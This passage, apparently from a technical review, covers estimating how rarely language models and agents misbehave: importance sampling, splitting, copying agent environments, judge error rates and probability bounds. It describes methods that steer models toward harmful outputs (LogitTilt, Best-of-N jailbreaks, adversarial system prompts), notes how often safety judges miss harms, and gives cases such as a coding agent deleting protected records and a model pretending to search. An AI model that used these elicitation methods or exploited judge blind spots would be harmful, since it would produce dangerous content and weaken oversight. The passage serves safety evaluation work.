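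After training, each GPT-2 estimate used 128 samples. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$, 95% of repeated estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is enough to tell $10^{-7}$ from $10^{-9}$, but usually not $10^{-8}$ from $3\times10^{-8}$.

These are the best-verified results for very rare events among the guided methods here, and they were obtained without levels. Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' Markov chain method on their own events and found no hits when the probability was below about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to the method's local changes, which seldom reach isolated groups of texts.

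However, the method needs a good surrogate instead of examples. A surrogate is easy to supply when the event is a particular word, but much harder when the event is "the agent deleted important data". A judge that reads finished text doesn't provide a gradient, because the tokens the model sampled are discrete. A curriculum of levels can still use such a judge, as long as its score is graded.

### When a wrong guide gives a wrong answer

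Importance sampling and twisted sequential Monte Carlo remain unbiased with a poor guide, provided the guided model can generate every event text that the original model can. In the two-token example, a twist four times too high for "Sorry" only added variance. If that twist were zero, the guided model would never write "Sorry". Every run would then return 0.0008, which is 20% too low, and taking more samples would not correct the error.

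A twist network that outputs logarithms can't return exactly zero, but it can come close. Suppose the guided model writes "Sorry" once in 10,000 responses and always completes the event. With 1,000 samples and no resampling, the estimate is still correct on average, at 0.001. But about 90% of runs contain no "Sorry" and return 0.0008. Most of the others contain one, which has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 0.0028.

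The effective sample size would not reveal the problem. In the 90% of runs without "Sorry", all the weights are equal, so it takes its maximum value. It can detect uneven weights only among the texts the guide has generated, which limits what the feedback in Iterative Unalignment can correct.

Xun and colleagues measured the same tendency to underestimate. They calculated how many samples each of 4,968 guided or fine-tuned samplers would need for a reliable estimate, then drew 960 from each. The 1,394 that needed fewer than 960 had a median error of about 7% on the low side. The others mostly underestimated the probability, and the shortfall grew with the number of samples they needed.

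One remedy they tested mixes the guided model's token probabilities with the original model's for the first part of a response, then lets the original model finish it. This brought every method they tried it on closer to the correct distribution. It appears to help because the guides make the versions of the behavior they have learned too likely.

A guide can also do worse than no guide. Liu and colleagues applied twisted sequential Monte Carlo to a request about illegal goods, for which Llama-3.1-8B had a 0.25% probability of giving a harmful answer. All five runs returned zero, whereas direct Monte Carlo with the same budget of 1,024 samples would have averaged between two and three hits per run. The guide had probably moved the model away from the harmful answers.

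Other mistakes bias the estimate even when the guide covers the whole event. The weights must use the exact probabilities from which the program sampled, so the estimate will be wrong if the program blocks unlikely tokens during generation but ignores the block in its weights. Another mistake is to estimate the normalizing constant of a graded potential instead of the probability of the event. Kim and colleagues' value of 0.0006 is the average of a toxicity probability raised to the tenth power, not the probability that a story crosses a particular threshold.

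A guide that suits one event may also miss much of a broader one. Liu and colleagues trained a twist for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the samples to estimate the probabilities of lower thresholds:

| Toxicity threshold | Direct Monte Carlo | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (used in training) | $4.4\times10^{-5}$ | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4.5 | $6.6\times10^{-5}$ | $5.5\times10^{-5}$ |
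| 4 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 3 | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ |

At a threshold of 3, the estimate is 61% too low. A perfect guide for the original event would never write a story that scores between 3 and 5, so its samples contain no information about how common such stories are. This matters when a developer later broadens the definition of harm. Training on a curriculum of levels would produce a twist for each threshold, so the developer could use an earlier twist trained on a milder event. Samples from that twist would also include the more severe cases.

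## Can the method be applied to agents?

Branching works for any random process that a program can pause, copy and restart, so in principle it works for agents. An agent's trajectory is the full record of a run: the model's outputs, its tool calls, the environment's responses, and whatever the agent stores in memory. Let $c_t$ stand for the model's context and memory before step $t$, and $e_t$ for the state of the environment, which includes files, running programs, databases and outside services. Each step has two random parts:

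$$a_t\sim P(\cdot\mid c_t),\qquad (o_t,e_{t+1})\sim E(\cdot\mid e_t,a_t).$$

The model samples an output $a_t$, such as a tool call. The environment returns a response $o_t$ and moves to a new state $e_{t+1}$. The agent software then adds both $a_t$ and $o_t$ to the context, giving $c_{t+1}$. If the context $c_t$ and the environment state $e_t$ include everything that affects the next step, the run is a Markov chain, and branching gives an unbiased estimate.

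Splitting therefore needs three things from an agent:

- a complete state, covering both $c_t$ and $e_t$, that a program can save and copy;
- fresh randomness after each copy, so that copies of one run can go separate ways;
- a score for partial progress toward the event, to decide which runs to copy.

No published study appears to have applied splitting to agent trajectories. Liu and colleagues used single responses, as did RareTrap. Yang and colleagues give an agent deleting a production database as one motivation for Iterative Unalignment, but they tested it only on text. The case for applying splitting to agents depends on whether agents can meet these requirements.

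### A coding agent that deletes data

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server but to keep a folder of customer records. The rare event is that some of the records are missing when the run ends. One route to it has three milestones:

| Milestone | Probability, given the previous one |
|---|---|
| The agent lists the records folder as a candidate for removal | 0.05 |
| It writes a cleanup script that would delete the folder | 0.1 |
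| It runs the script without checking it, and records disappear | 0.02 |

The probability of deleting records by this route is

$$0.05\times0.1\times0.02=10^{-4}.$$

Direct Monte Carlo needs about a million runs to estimate this to within 10%. With splitting, the developer starts $N$ runs at each stage, and in the ideal case the relative variance is

$$\frac1N\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}+\frac{0.9}{0.1}+\frac{0.98}{0.02}\right)=\frac{19+9+49}{N}=\frac{77}{N}.$$

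A relative error of 10% then requires $N=7{,}700$. About 385 of the first 7,700 runs reach the first milestone, and the program saves the state of each one at that point. It makes 20 copies of each saved state and continues them. About 770 of these copies reach the second milestone. The program makes ten copies of each, and about 154 of those end in a deletion. The total is 23,100 runs, about 43 times fewer than direct Monte Carlo requires, and two-thirds of them start partway through the task. At 426,000 tokens per run, the average in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, splitting uses fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with 426 billion for direct Monte Carlo.

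The last stage contributes 49 of the 77 units of variance, so it is the best place for another milestone. Dividing it into two stages with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, instead of one with a probability of 0.02, would cut the total to about 16,400 runs. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), on splitting in formal models of systems, also notes that efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. Most automatic methods for such models choose levels by estimating the chance of moving up from one to the next. For an agent, the developer would have to estimate those chances from trial runs.

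The calculation also assumes that all states at a milestone are equally dangerous. But the 7,700 second-stage runs start from only 385 saved states, and a few of those may account for most of the risk. If the chance of eventual deletion varied between states with a standard deviation twice its mean, the relative error would rise from 10% to about 14%.

### Deletions that skip the milestones

A more serious problem is that the agent may delete the records by another route. For example, it might run the project's test suite, and the suite's setup code might empty the records folder, without the agent ever listing the folder for removal or writing a cleanup script. If this happens in three runs out of 10,000, the true probability of losing records is $4\times10^{-4}$, but an estimate based on the milestones would be about $10^{-4}$, and repeating the procedure would give about the same result.

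The developer can notice the problem only by finishing the runs that miss a milestone and checking the folder after each one. The 7,700 first-stage runs should then include two or three deletions by the test suite, though there is a 10% chance that they include none. Adding these deletions makes the estimate correct on average, but that part of the estimate is direct Monte Carlo, with a relative error of about 66%.

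Weighted ensemble makes this correction automatically, because Liu and colleagues keep at least one particle in every occupied bin. Runs that have passed no milestone therefore continue, weighted by their share of the probability. Suppose this group has a quarter of 7,700 particles and 95% of the probability. The estimates would be correct on average, but about 54% of them would contain no deletion by the test suite and come out near $10^{-4}$. An estimate with one such deletion would come out near $6\times10^{-4}$.

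Milestones that no deletion can avoid would be better, but they tend to be the least useful. To delete anything, the agent needs permission to change the folder, which it may have from the start. It must also instruct the operating system to remove or overwrite something, but that happens at the last moment. A learned score would need examples of deletions, which occur in only a few of every 10,000 ordinary runs.

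### Copying the agent and its environment

Software for copying agents has improved quickly, mainly because agents solve more tasks when they can try several continuations from the same point. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies a running container, the isolated environment in which an agent's tools operate, including its programs, memory, files and internal network. Copies share memory until one of them changes it, which keeps copying fast. In a chip-design task, the system cut the time per copy from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. Making the approximately 15,400 copies in the deletion example one after another would take a little over four hours at the new speed, compared with more than two weeks at the old one.

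An exact copy also includes the state of any random number generator in the container. TimeTravelContainer can run a language model inside the container, and two copies of that model could draw the same tokens and produce the same trajectory. The program must give each copy a new random seed without changing random values the run has already generated, such as a password. A model on an outside server normally draws new tokens for each request, unless the request fixes the seed or the server returns a stored answer.

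Copying an agent in the middle of a model call causes more problems. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that copying a process with live network connections can leave broken connections and locks that nothing will release. DeltaBox moves the connections to a separate process, which receives any reply in progress and holds it until the agent resumes. If several copies received that same reply, they would all take the same next step. Copying between model calls avoids this problem.

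The saved state must also include everything the agent's programs depend on. If a program is connected to a database, the copied agent needs its own copy of the database, as *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out. Existing systems don't always preserve the whole state. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a copied agent loses its pending model actions and any permissions that have expired or that allow only a limited number of uses. These are sensible security rules, but a copy that has lost permission to delete files can no longer cause the event.

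To handle outside services, *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records how to reverse each change an agent makes to a remote database. This lets one agent go back and try again, but 20 copies running at once would each need a separate database. Planarian therefore blocks copies from using a remote service unless the service can branch its own data.

When Planarian returns an agent to an earlier state, it also gives the agent a description of its previous attempts. This helps the agent finish its task but would distort a probability estimate, because an agent that has read that its last attempt deleted customer records will probably behave differently from one that hasn't. For splitting, the program must restore the model's context exactly.

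### Live services, long runs and several agents

Some actions cannot be reversed. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying a laptop for a school. The agent authorizes payment to one supplier, then returns to an earlier state to consider another, but this does not cancel the first authorization. The paper's software records past authorizations and rejects any copy or restoration that could not continue safely. This protects the school's money, but it also lets earlier branches affect what later ones can do, and splitting needs branches that do not affect each other.

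Live websites have the same problem even when the agent buys nothing. Twenty copies sharing an account may reach a request limit that one agent would not, and the resulting errors could change what they do next. Other users may also change a page between two copies' visits. Planarian's consistency guarantee assumes that other users do not affect the data the agent sees, which is reasonable for a private database but not for a public website. A server may also store hidden information about a session, so two states that look identical could behave differently.

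Each copy saves more computation in a long run, because the earlier work isn't repeated, but long runs also take more computation to score. If a language model rereads the whole transcript after each of 100 tool calls, it processes about 50 times the length of the final transcript. Simple programs can check many milestones instead, for instance by looking for the folder's name in a script. A judge would then need to read only the few runs in which a program cannot determine what happened.

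When several agents work together, the state includes all of their contexts and any messages in transit between them. Suppose a cleanup agent must ask a reviewing agent for permission to delete a folder. If the program makes 20 copies of the cleanup agent but keeps only one reviewer, the reviewer will receive 20 requests, which would never happen in a real run, so the program has to copy both agents together. This is easiest when all the agents run in one container, but pausing the container can still change the order in which messages arrive from outside.

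### Resampling with simulated tools

The closest existing work on agents uses direct Monte Carlo. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new OpenAI model write another. They used the share of new responses that showed a given misbehavior as their forecast of its rate after release. Like branching, their method reuses unfinished conversations, but it does not select the ones closest to a failure. They acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, and suggest that future versions oversample risky cases and correct for the oversampling.

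For agents, a language model simulated the tools, using about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

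Simulated environments might be the most practical setting for splitting because they are much easier to copy than live ones. But the original trajectory is less useful when the new run takes a very different path, and splitting is designed to follow unusual paths. So the simulator would probably be least accurate in the runs that matter most.

Differences between the test environment and the real one can also cause larger errors than the sampling errors that splitting reduces. In the ChatGPT experiments, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search while using its browser as a calculator at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses. The measured rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the two environments.

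*Predicting rare LLM failures*, a LessWrong post, proposes a way to avoid copying. The approach measures how often altered versions of the model fail, in a range where failures are common, and extrapolates to the original model. The post suggests applying this to whole multi-turn evaluations, which would require neither milestones nor saved states. However, the extrapolation relies on an observed trend that, as the post warns, may not hold in other settings.

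### BLOOM-WILT searches for examples

Developers may find one realistic failure more useful than an estimate of its probability, because they can study the failure and train against it. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) makes this argument and presents a method for finding such failures in conversations. The method extends BLOOM, a tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the resulting transcripts from 0 to 10.

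The new method changes both sides of the conversation. The auditor revises its strategy after seeing which earlier attempts scored highest. Meanwhile, a technique called LogitTilt alters the tested model's token probabilities:

$$q(x_t)\propto P(x_t\mid h,x_{1:t-1})\;P(x_t\mid s,h,x_{1:t-1})^{\beta}.$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, and $s$ is a set of added instructions to show the behavior and an opening phrase that makes a refusal less likely. LogitTilt favors tokens that are likely both with and without the instructions. Suppose the only options are "Sure" and "Sorry", with ordinary probabilities of 1% and 99%, and the instructions change these to 90% and 10%. The tilted probability of "Sure" is then 8% with $\beta=1$ and 45% with $\beta=2$. LogitTilt also blocks tokens whose ordinary probability is below a chosen minimum, so the replies remain plausible for the unaltered model.

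Skapars and Manino tested four models with three to five billion parameters on eight behaviors, using 100 three-turn scenarios for each behavior. The combined method scored higher than ordinary BLOOM with the same amount of computation in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. When Qwen3.5-4B was tested for encouraging self-harm, the average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. In six single-reply tests, it took the best of 11 to 898 ordinary samples, with a median of 48.5, to match the average score of one LogitTilt sample.

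None of these figures is the probability of a behavior. The score measures how strongly the behavior appears in transcripts that the method selected, and the number of samples needed depends on the scenarios as well as the model. In principle, the developer could correct for the tilt with importance weights, since both sets of token probabilities are available. In the example with $\beta=2$, "Sure" would get a weight of $0.01/0.45$, or about 0.02. The weights would not correct for versions of the behavior that the blocked tokens exclude, or for the auditor changing its messages in response to earlier scores. Estimating a probability would require a fixed distribution of conversations and an unselected sample from it.

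The experiments also involve no tools, so they do not test how well the method finds agent failures. A future version that could find them would complement splitting. For example, if it found an agent emptying the records folder through the test suite, the developer would learn, before making any estimate, that the planned milestones miss a route to the event.

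## What does an estimate say about safety?

Suppose a developer runs splitting and announces that a model answers a certain request harmfully with probability $10^{-6}$. That number supports a conclusion about safety only if four separate claims hold:

- the estimator is unbiased, or right on average;
- this particular run came close to the true probability;
- the outputs that the judge flags are the harm that the developer cares about;
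- the prompts and settings in the test match those in use.

A proof can settle whether the estimator is unbiased. The other three claims need evidence from outside the proof.

### Right on average, wrong in most runs

An estimator that returns 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and $100p$ in the remaining run is unbiased, because its average is $0.99\times0+0.01\times100p=p$. But a single run will almost always show no risk, and otherwise it will show a risk 100 times too high. Ten runs will all return zero about 90% of the time. The spread between them is then zero, so the usual error bar would suggest perfect precision.

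Real splitting runs can come close to this. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues simulated a point that moves at random from one valley to another through either of two channels. They used 100 particles and scored each by its horizontal position. Among the runs that reached the second valley, only about four in 10,000 did so entirely through the upper channel. Their estimates were nearly 8,000 times larger than those from runs through the lower channel, and they supplied about three-quarters of the overall average. A typical run therefore gave an estimate about four times too low. When the score was distance from the starting valley, the runs divided about evenly between the channels and the estimates varied much less. A language model could also have two channels to harmful answers, for instance if some answers begin with compliance and others with a refusal.

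Even with a perfect score, the estimates are somewhat skewed. For a version that removes one particle at a time, the theory that Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues cite implies that the median estimate is about $p^{1/(2n)}$ times the true probability $p$, where $n$ is the number of particles. With $p=10^{-10}$, the median is 11% too low with 100 particles and about a third of the true value with ten.

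Liu and colleagues prove that weighted ensemble estimates follow a normal distribution when the number of particles is large enough. Their toxic-story runs used too few particles for this to hold. Even in the best version, the standard deviation was about one and a half times the average, and a normal distribution with that spread would be negative about a quarter of the time. An interval of two standard errors around the average of a few such runs is therefore unreliable.

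### Checks that can expose a bad estimate

Repeating the whole run is the simplest check. With enough repeats, it reveals large variation between runs, but not an error that all the runs share. Repeated GA-AMLS runs gave similar estimates even when those estimates were far too low.

Counting ancestors can reveal that an estimate is fragile from a single run. In one run by Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, all 20 final particles descended from two ancestors. For text, the program can record which opening each harmful answer came from. If $s_a$ is the share of the estimate that comes from opening $a$, then $1/\sum_a s_a^2$ gives an effective number of openings. Shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2, which means the estimate depends on little more than one sampled opening.

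The effective sample size of the final weights is a poor measure of an estimate's reliability. Liu and colleagues report an effective sample size of 4,085 for weighted ensemble with random bins, compared with about 750 for the versions guided by hidden states, but the random-bin version returned an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

A developer can also test the method on events of known probability. The model's token probabilities give the exact chance that an answer starts with a particular sequence of tokens, and direct Monte Carlo can estimate the probability of a milder version of the harm. A method that misses the probability of a $10^{-3}$ event by a factor of ten should not be trusted at $10^{-6}$. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the model may reach the rarer event by a different route.

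### When the judge errs more often than the model

A judge can be wrong far more often than the model misbehaves. Suppose the true rate is $10^{-6}$, and the judge catches every harmful output but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. The measured rate is

$$10^{-6}+10^{-4}\times(1-10^{-6})\approx1.01\times10^{-4},$$

about 100 times too high. Some 99% of the flagged outputs are mistakes, so a splitting run that worked perfectly would end with about ten harmful answers among 1,000 particles. More particles would only measure the wrong number more precisely. If a new version of the model halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall by half a percent.

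In principle the Rogan–Gladen correction can subtract the false alarms. To recover the true rate to within 10%, the developer would need to know the false alarm rate to within $10^{-7}$, which takes about ten billion harmless outputs with human labels. Direct Monte Carlo with a human judging every output would need only 100 million. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, analyze this problem for a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance $\alpha$. The variance in their test includes the term

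$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0},$$

where $f$ is the judge's false alarm rate and $n_0$ is the number of harmless outputs in the human-labeled set. This term stays the same however many outputs the judge labels. Their illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, where a modest $n_0$ is enough.

People can do much less work by reading only the flagged outputs and multiplying the measured rate by the share that is truly harmful. If that share is 1%, estimating it to within 10% of its value takes about 10,000 independent flagged outputs. Splitting is good at producing flagged outputs, but those that share an ancestor count for less because they are not independent. The reviewers must also be very accurate, because wrongly confirming one false alarm in 100 would roughly double the estimate.

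In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, mostly from jailbreak attacks on four models, and rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Angell and colleagues used the same judge with an equivalent cutoff, but on plain requests, where the share of flagged outputs that people would rate harmful could be quite different.

The study also covered Best-of-N, an attack that slightly alters a prompt and samples again, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest apparent success rate of the attacks tested and the lowest after correction for false alarms. Splitting also searches many outputs for the few a judge flags, so it probably collects the judge's mistakes in the same way.

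Adding more judges may not help. On a subset of the flagged outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, four other judges did little better than chance. For some behaviors they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The human labelers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Their labels are a reasonable measure of a model's willingness to comply, but they overstate the damage the answers could do.

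### Harms that the judge misses

Published error rates vary widely between judges and tests. *RealGuard* (2026) measures performance on responses from five benchmarks, and *BELLS-O* (2026) uses 100 harmful examples in each of 11 categories. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a language model judge with human labels on 500 outputs. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) includes a test on 105 harmful requests that the model answers.

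| Judge | Harms missed | Harmless cases flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 46% | – | *RealGuard* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 47% | – | *RealGuard* |
| WildGuard | 28% | – | *RealGuard* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13% to 58%, by category | – | *BELLS-O* |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% to 36%, by category | – | *BELLS-O* |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 0% to 15%, by category | – | *BELLS-O* |
| Language model judge | 1.6% | 14% | *SARSteer* |
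| Llama Guard 3, on answered requests | 95% | 0.5% to 1.9% | *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* |

If there were no false alarms, the true rate would be almost twice the measured one with a judge that missed 46% of harms, and 20 times the measured one with a judge that missed 95%. A developer could correct for this only if the judge missed the same share of harms in the tested model's answers as in the benchmark. That seems unlikely for Llama Guard 3, which caught 30% of harms on average across 24 other benchmarks but only 5% of the harmful requests that the model answered. Splitting cannot correct for the misses, because it counts only the outputs that the judge flags as harmful.

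Some judges do agree closely with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator labeled 185 responses for unsafe compliance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This is good evidence that the judge can measure common failures, but samples of this size cannot show that a judge is accurate enough for rare ones. Even if the *SARSteer* judge had made no mistakes on its 314 harmless outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate would be about 1%, which is 10,000 times a harm rate of $10^{-6}$.

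### Bounds without sampling error

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid sampling error by adding up the probabilities of specific harmful answers. They search the tree of possible continuations of one prompt.

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model, and find the direction in the tested model's hidden states that separates their averages.
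2. Give each partial answer a priority, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of how closely its hidden states align with the harmful direction.
3. Extend the partial answer with the highest priority by each of its $K$ most probable next tokens.
4. If the judge flags an extension, add its probability to the total and stop extending it.
5. Return to step 3 until half the computing budget is gone, then use the other half to continue the most promising partial answers with their most probable tokens.

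The flagged branches never overlap, so their total probability cannot exceed the probability of harm. A poor choice of direction wastes computation but cannot make this lower bound wrong. The total also never falls as the search continues, whereas an empirical estimate can rise or fall and end above or below the true value.

The guarantee applies to one prompt, with a given maximum answer length and particular sampling settings. It defines harm as whatever the judge labels harmful, and assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Most of the experiments judged answers by searching for forbidden words, which satisfies this assumption. The assumption would fail for a judge that labels an answer harmless if it later refutes its own harmful claim.

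This guarantee, like the one in *SCARCE*, is only a lower bound on the risk, so it can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues get upper bounds from Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard confidence interval for counts from independent samples. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the two bounds are far apart. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, they were $4\times10^{-7}$ and 5.2%. Across the experiments, the nonzero lower bounds ranged from about $10^{-39}$ to $10^{-6}$.

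The tree search's lower bound can be extremely loose even when harm is common. In one test of Llama-3.1-8B, 8.6% of ordinary samples were harmful, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit was 2.4%. The tree search gave $4\times10^{-9}$, nearly six million times lower. The bound is therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk, though the search does give the developer harmful answers and their exact probabilities.

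Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute a sound upper bound as well. Their program also explores the tree, but it keeps a record of the harmless answers too. Let $V$ be the total probability of answers confirmed as harmful, and $U$ the probability of everything still unresolved. Then

$$V\le p\le V+U.$$

The program always works on the most probable unresolved text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer model calls to resolve every text above a chosen probability.

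They tested the program on five models, with answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. For toxic continuations from Qwen3-4B, it certified 142 of 300 prompts as safe, which here means at most a 10% probability of a toxic answer. Over all 300 prompts, the lower bound averaged 9% and the upper bound 32%. To reach an upper bound of $10^{-6}$, the program would have to confirm harmless answers with a total probability of at least 99.9999%. In the published settings, it can set aside up to 1% of the probability at each step as unresolved, so it would rarely come close to that total. Longer answers make the task harder because they spread the probability over more texts.

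At such small probabilities, a large independent sample gives a more practical upper limit. If none of three million independent answers is flagged, the judged rate is below $10^{-6}$ at 95% confidence. A splitting run that returns zero doesn't give such a limit, because its particles are not independent and may all have missed the event.

### From one prompt to a billion queries

If each of a billion queries a day had a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing a harmful answer, users would receive about 1,000 harmful answers a day. But the probability varies widely between real queries, and even a small change of wording can change it.

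Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was $5\times10^{-12}$ with the original wording and $1.5\times10^{-3}$ with the worst rewording. Direct sampling on the worst rewordings generally agreed with the high estimates, but $5\times10^{-12}$ is too small to check that way. It comes from importance sampling, which may have missed some harmful answers.

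If those figures are right, a billion queries with the original wording would produce 0.005 harmful answers on average. If one user in a thousand chose the other wording, the expected number would be

$$10^6\times1.5\times10^{-3}=1{,}500.$$

A developer who tested only the original wording would conclude that the model was safe for this request. To forecast how often the behavior will occur in deployment, the developer has to sample queries in proportion to how often people send them and estimate a probability for each.

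The queries with the highest probabilities may be too rare to appear in such a sample. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a probability above $\tau$ as $1-F(\tau)^n$, where $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries at or below $\tau$. They fitted this to 30% of their rewordings, about 2,300, and it predicted the other 5,400 well. A forecast for a billion queries would extrapolate to about 400,000 times as many queries as they fitted, which this experiment does not test.

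All of these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and adversarial users break that assumption. They can retry a prompt until it works. If each attempt has a $10^{-4}$ probability of producing a harmful answer, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 attempts. They can also search for better prompts and share them. Suppose attackers find a prompt that works 10% of the time and send it 10,000 times a day. That would be 0.001% of the traffic, but it would produce about 1,000 harmful answers, as many as all billion queries in the first example.

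Including known attacks in the test helps somewhat. Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with a collection of adversarial system prompts, then drew 300 combinations at random for each task. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations had more than a 10% chance of causing a leak for every model. That figure applies to their collection of attacks, and a new jailbreak could raise the risk for requests that the test certified as safe.
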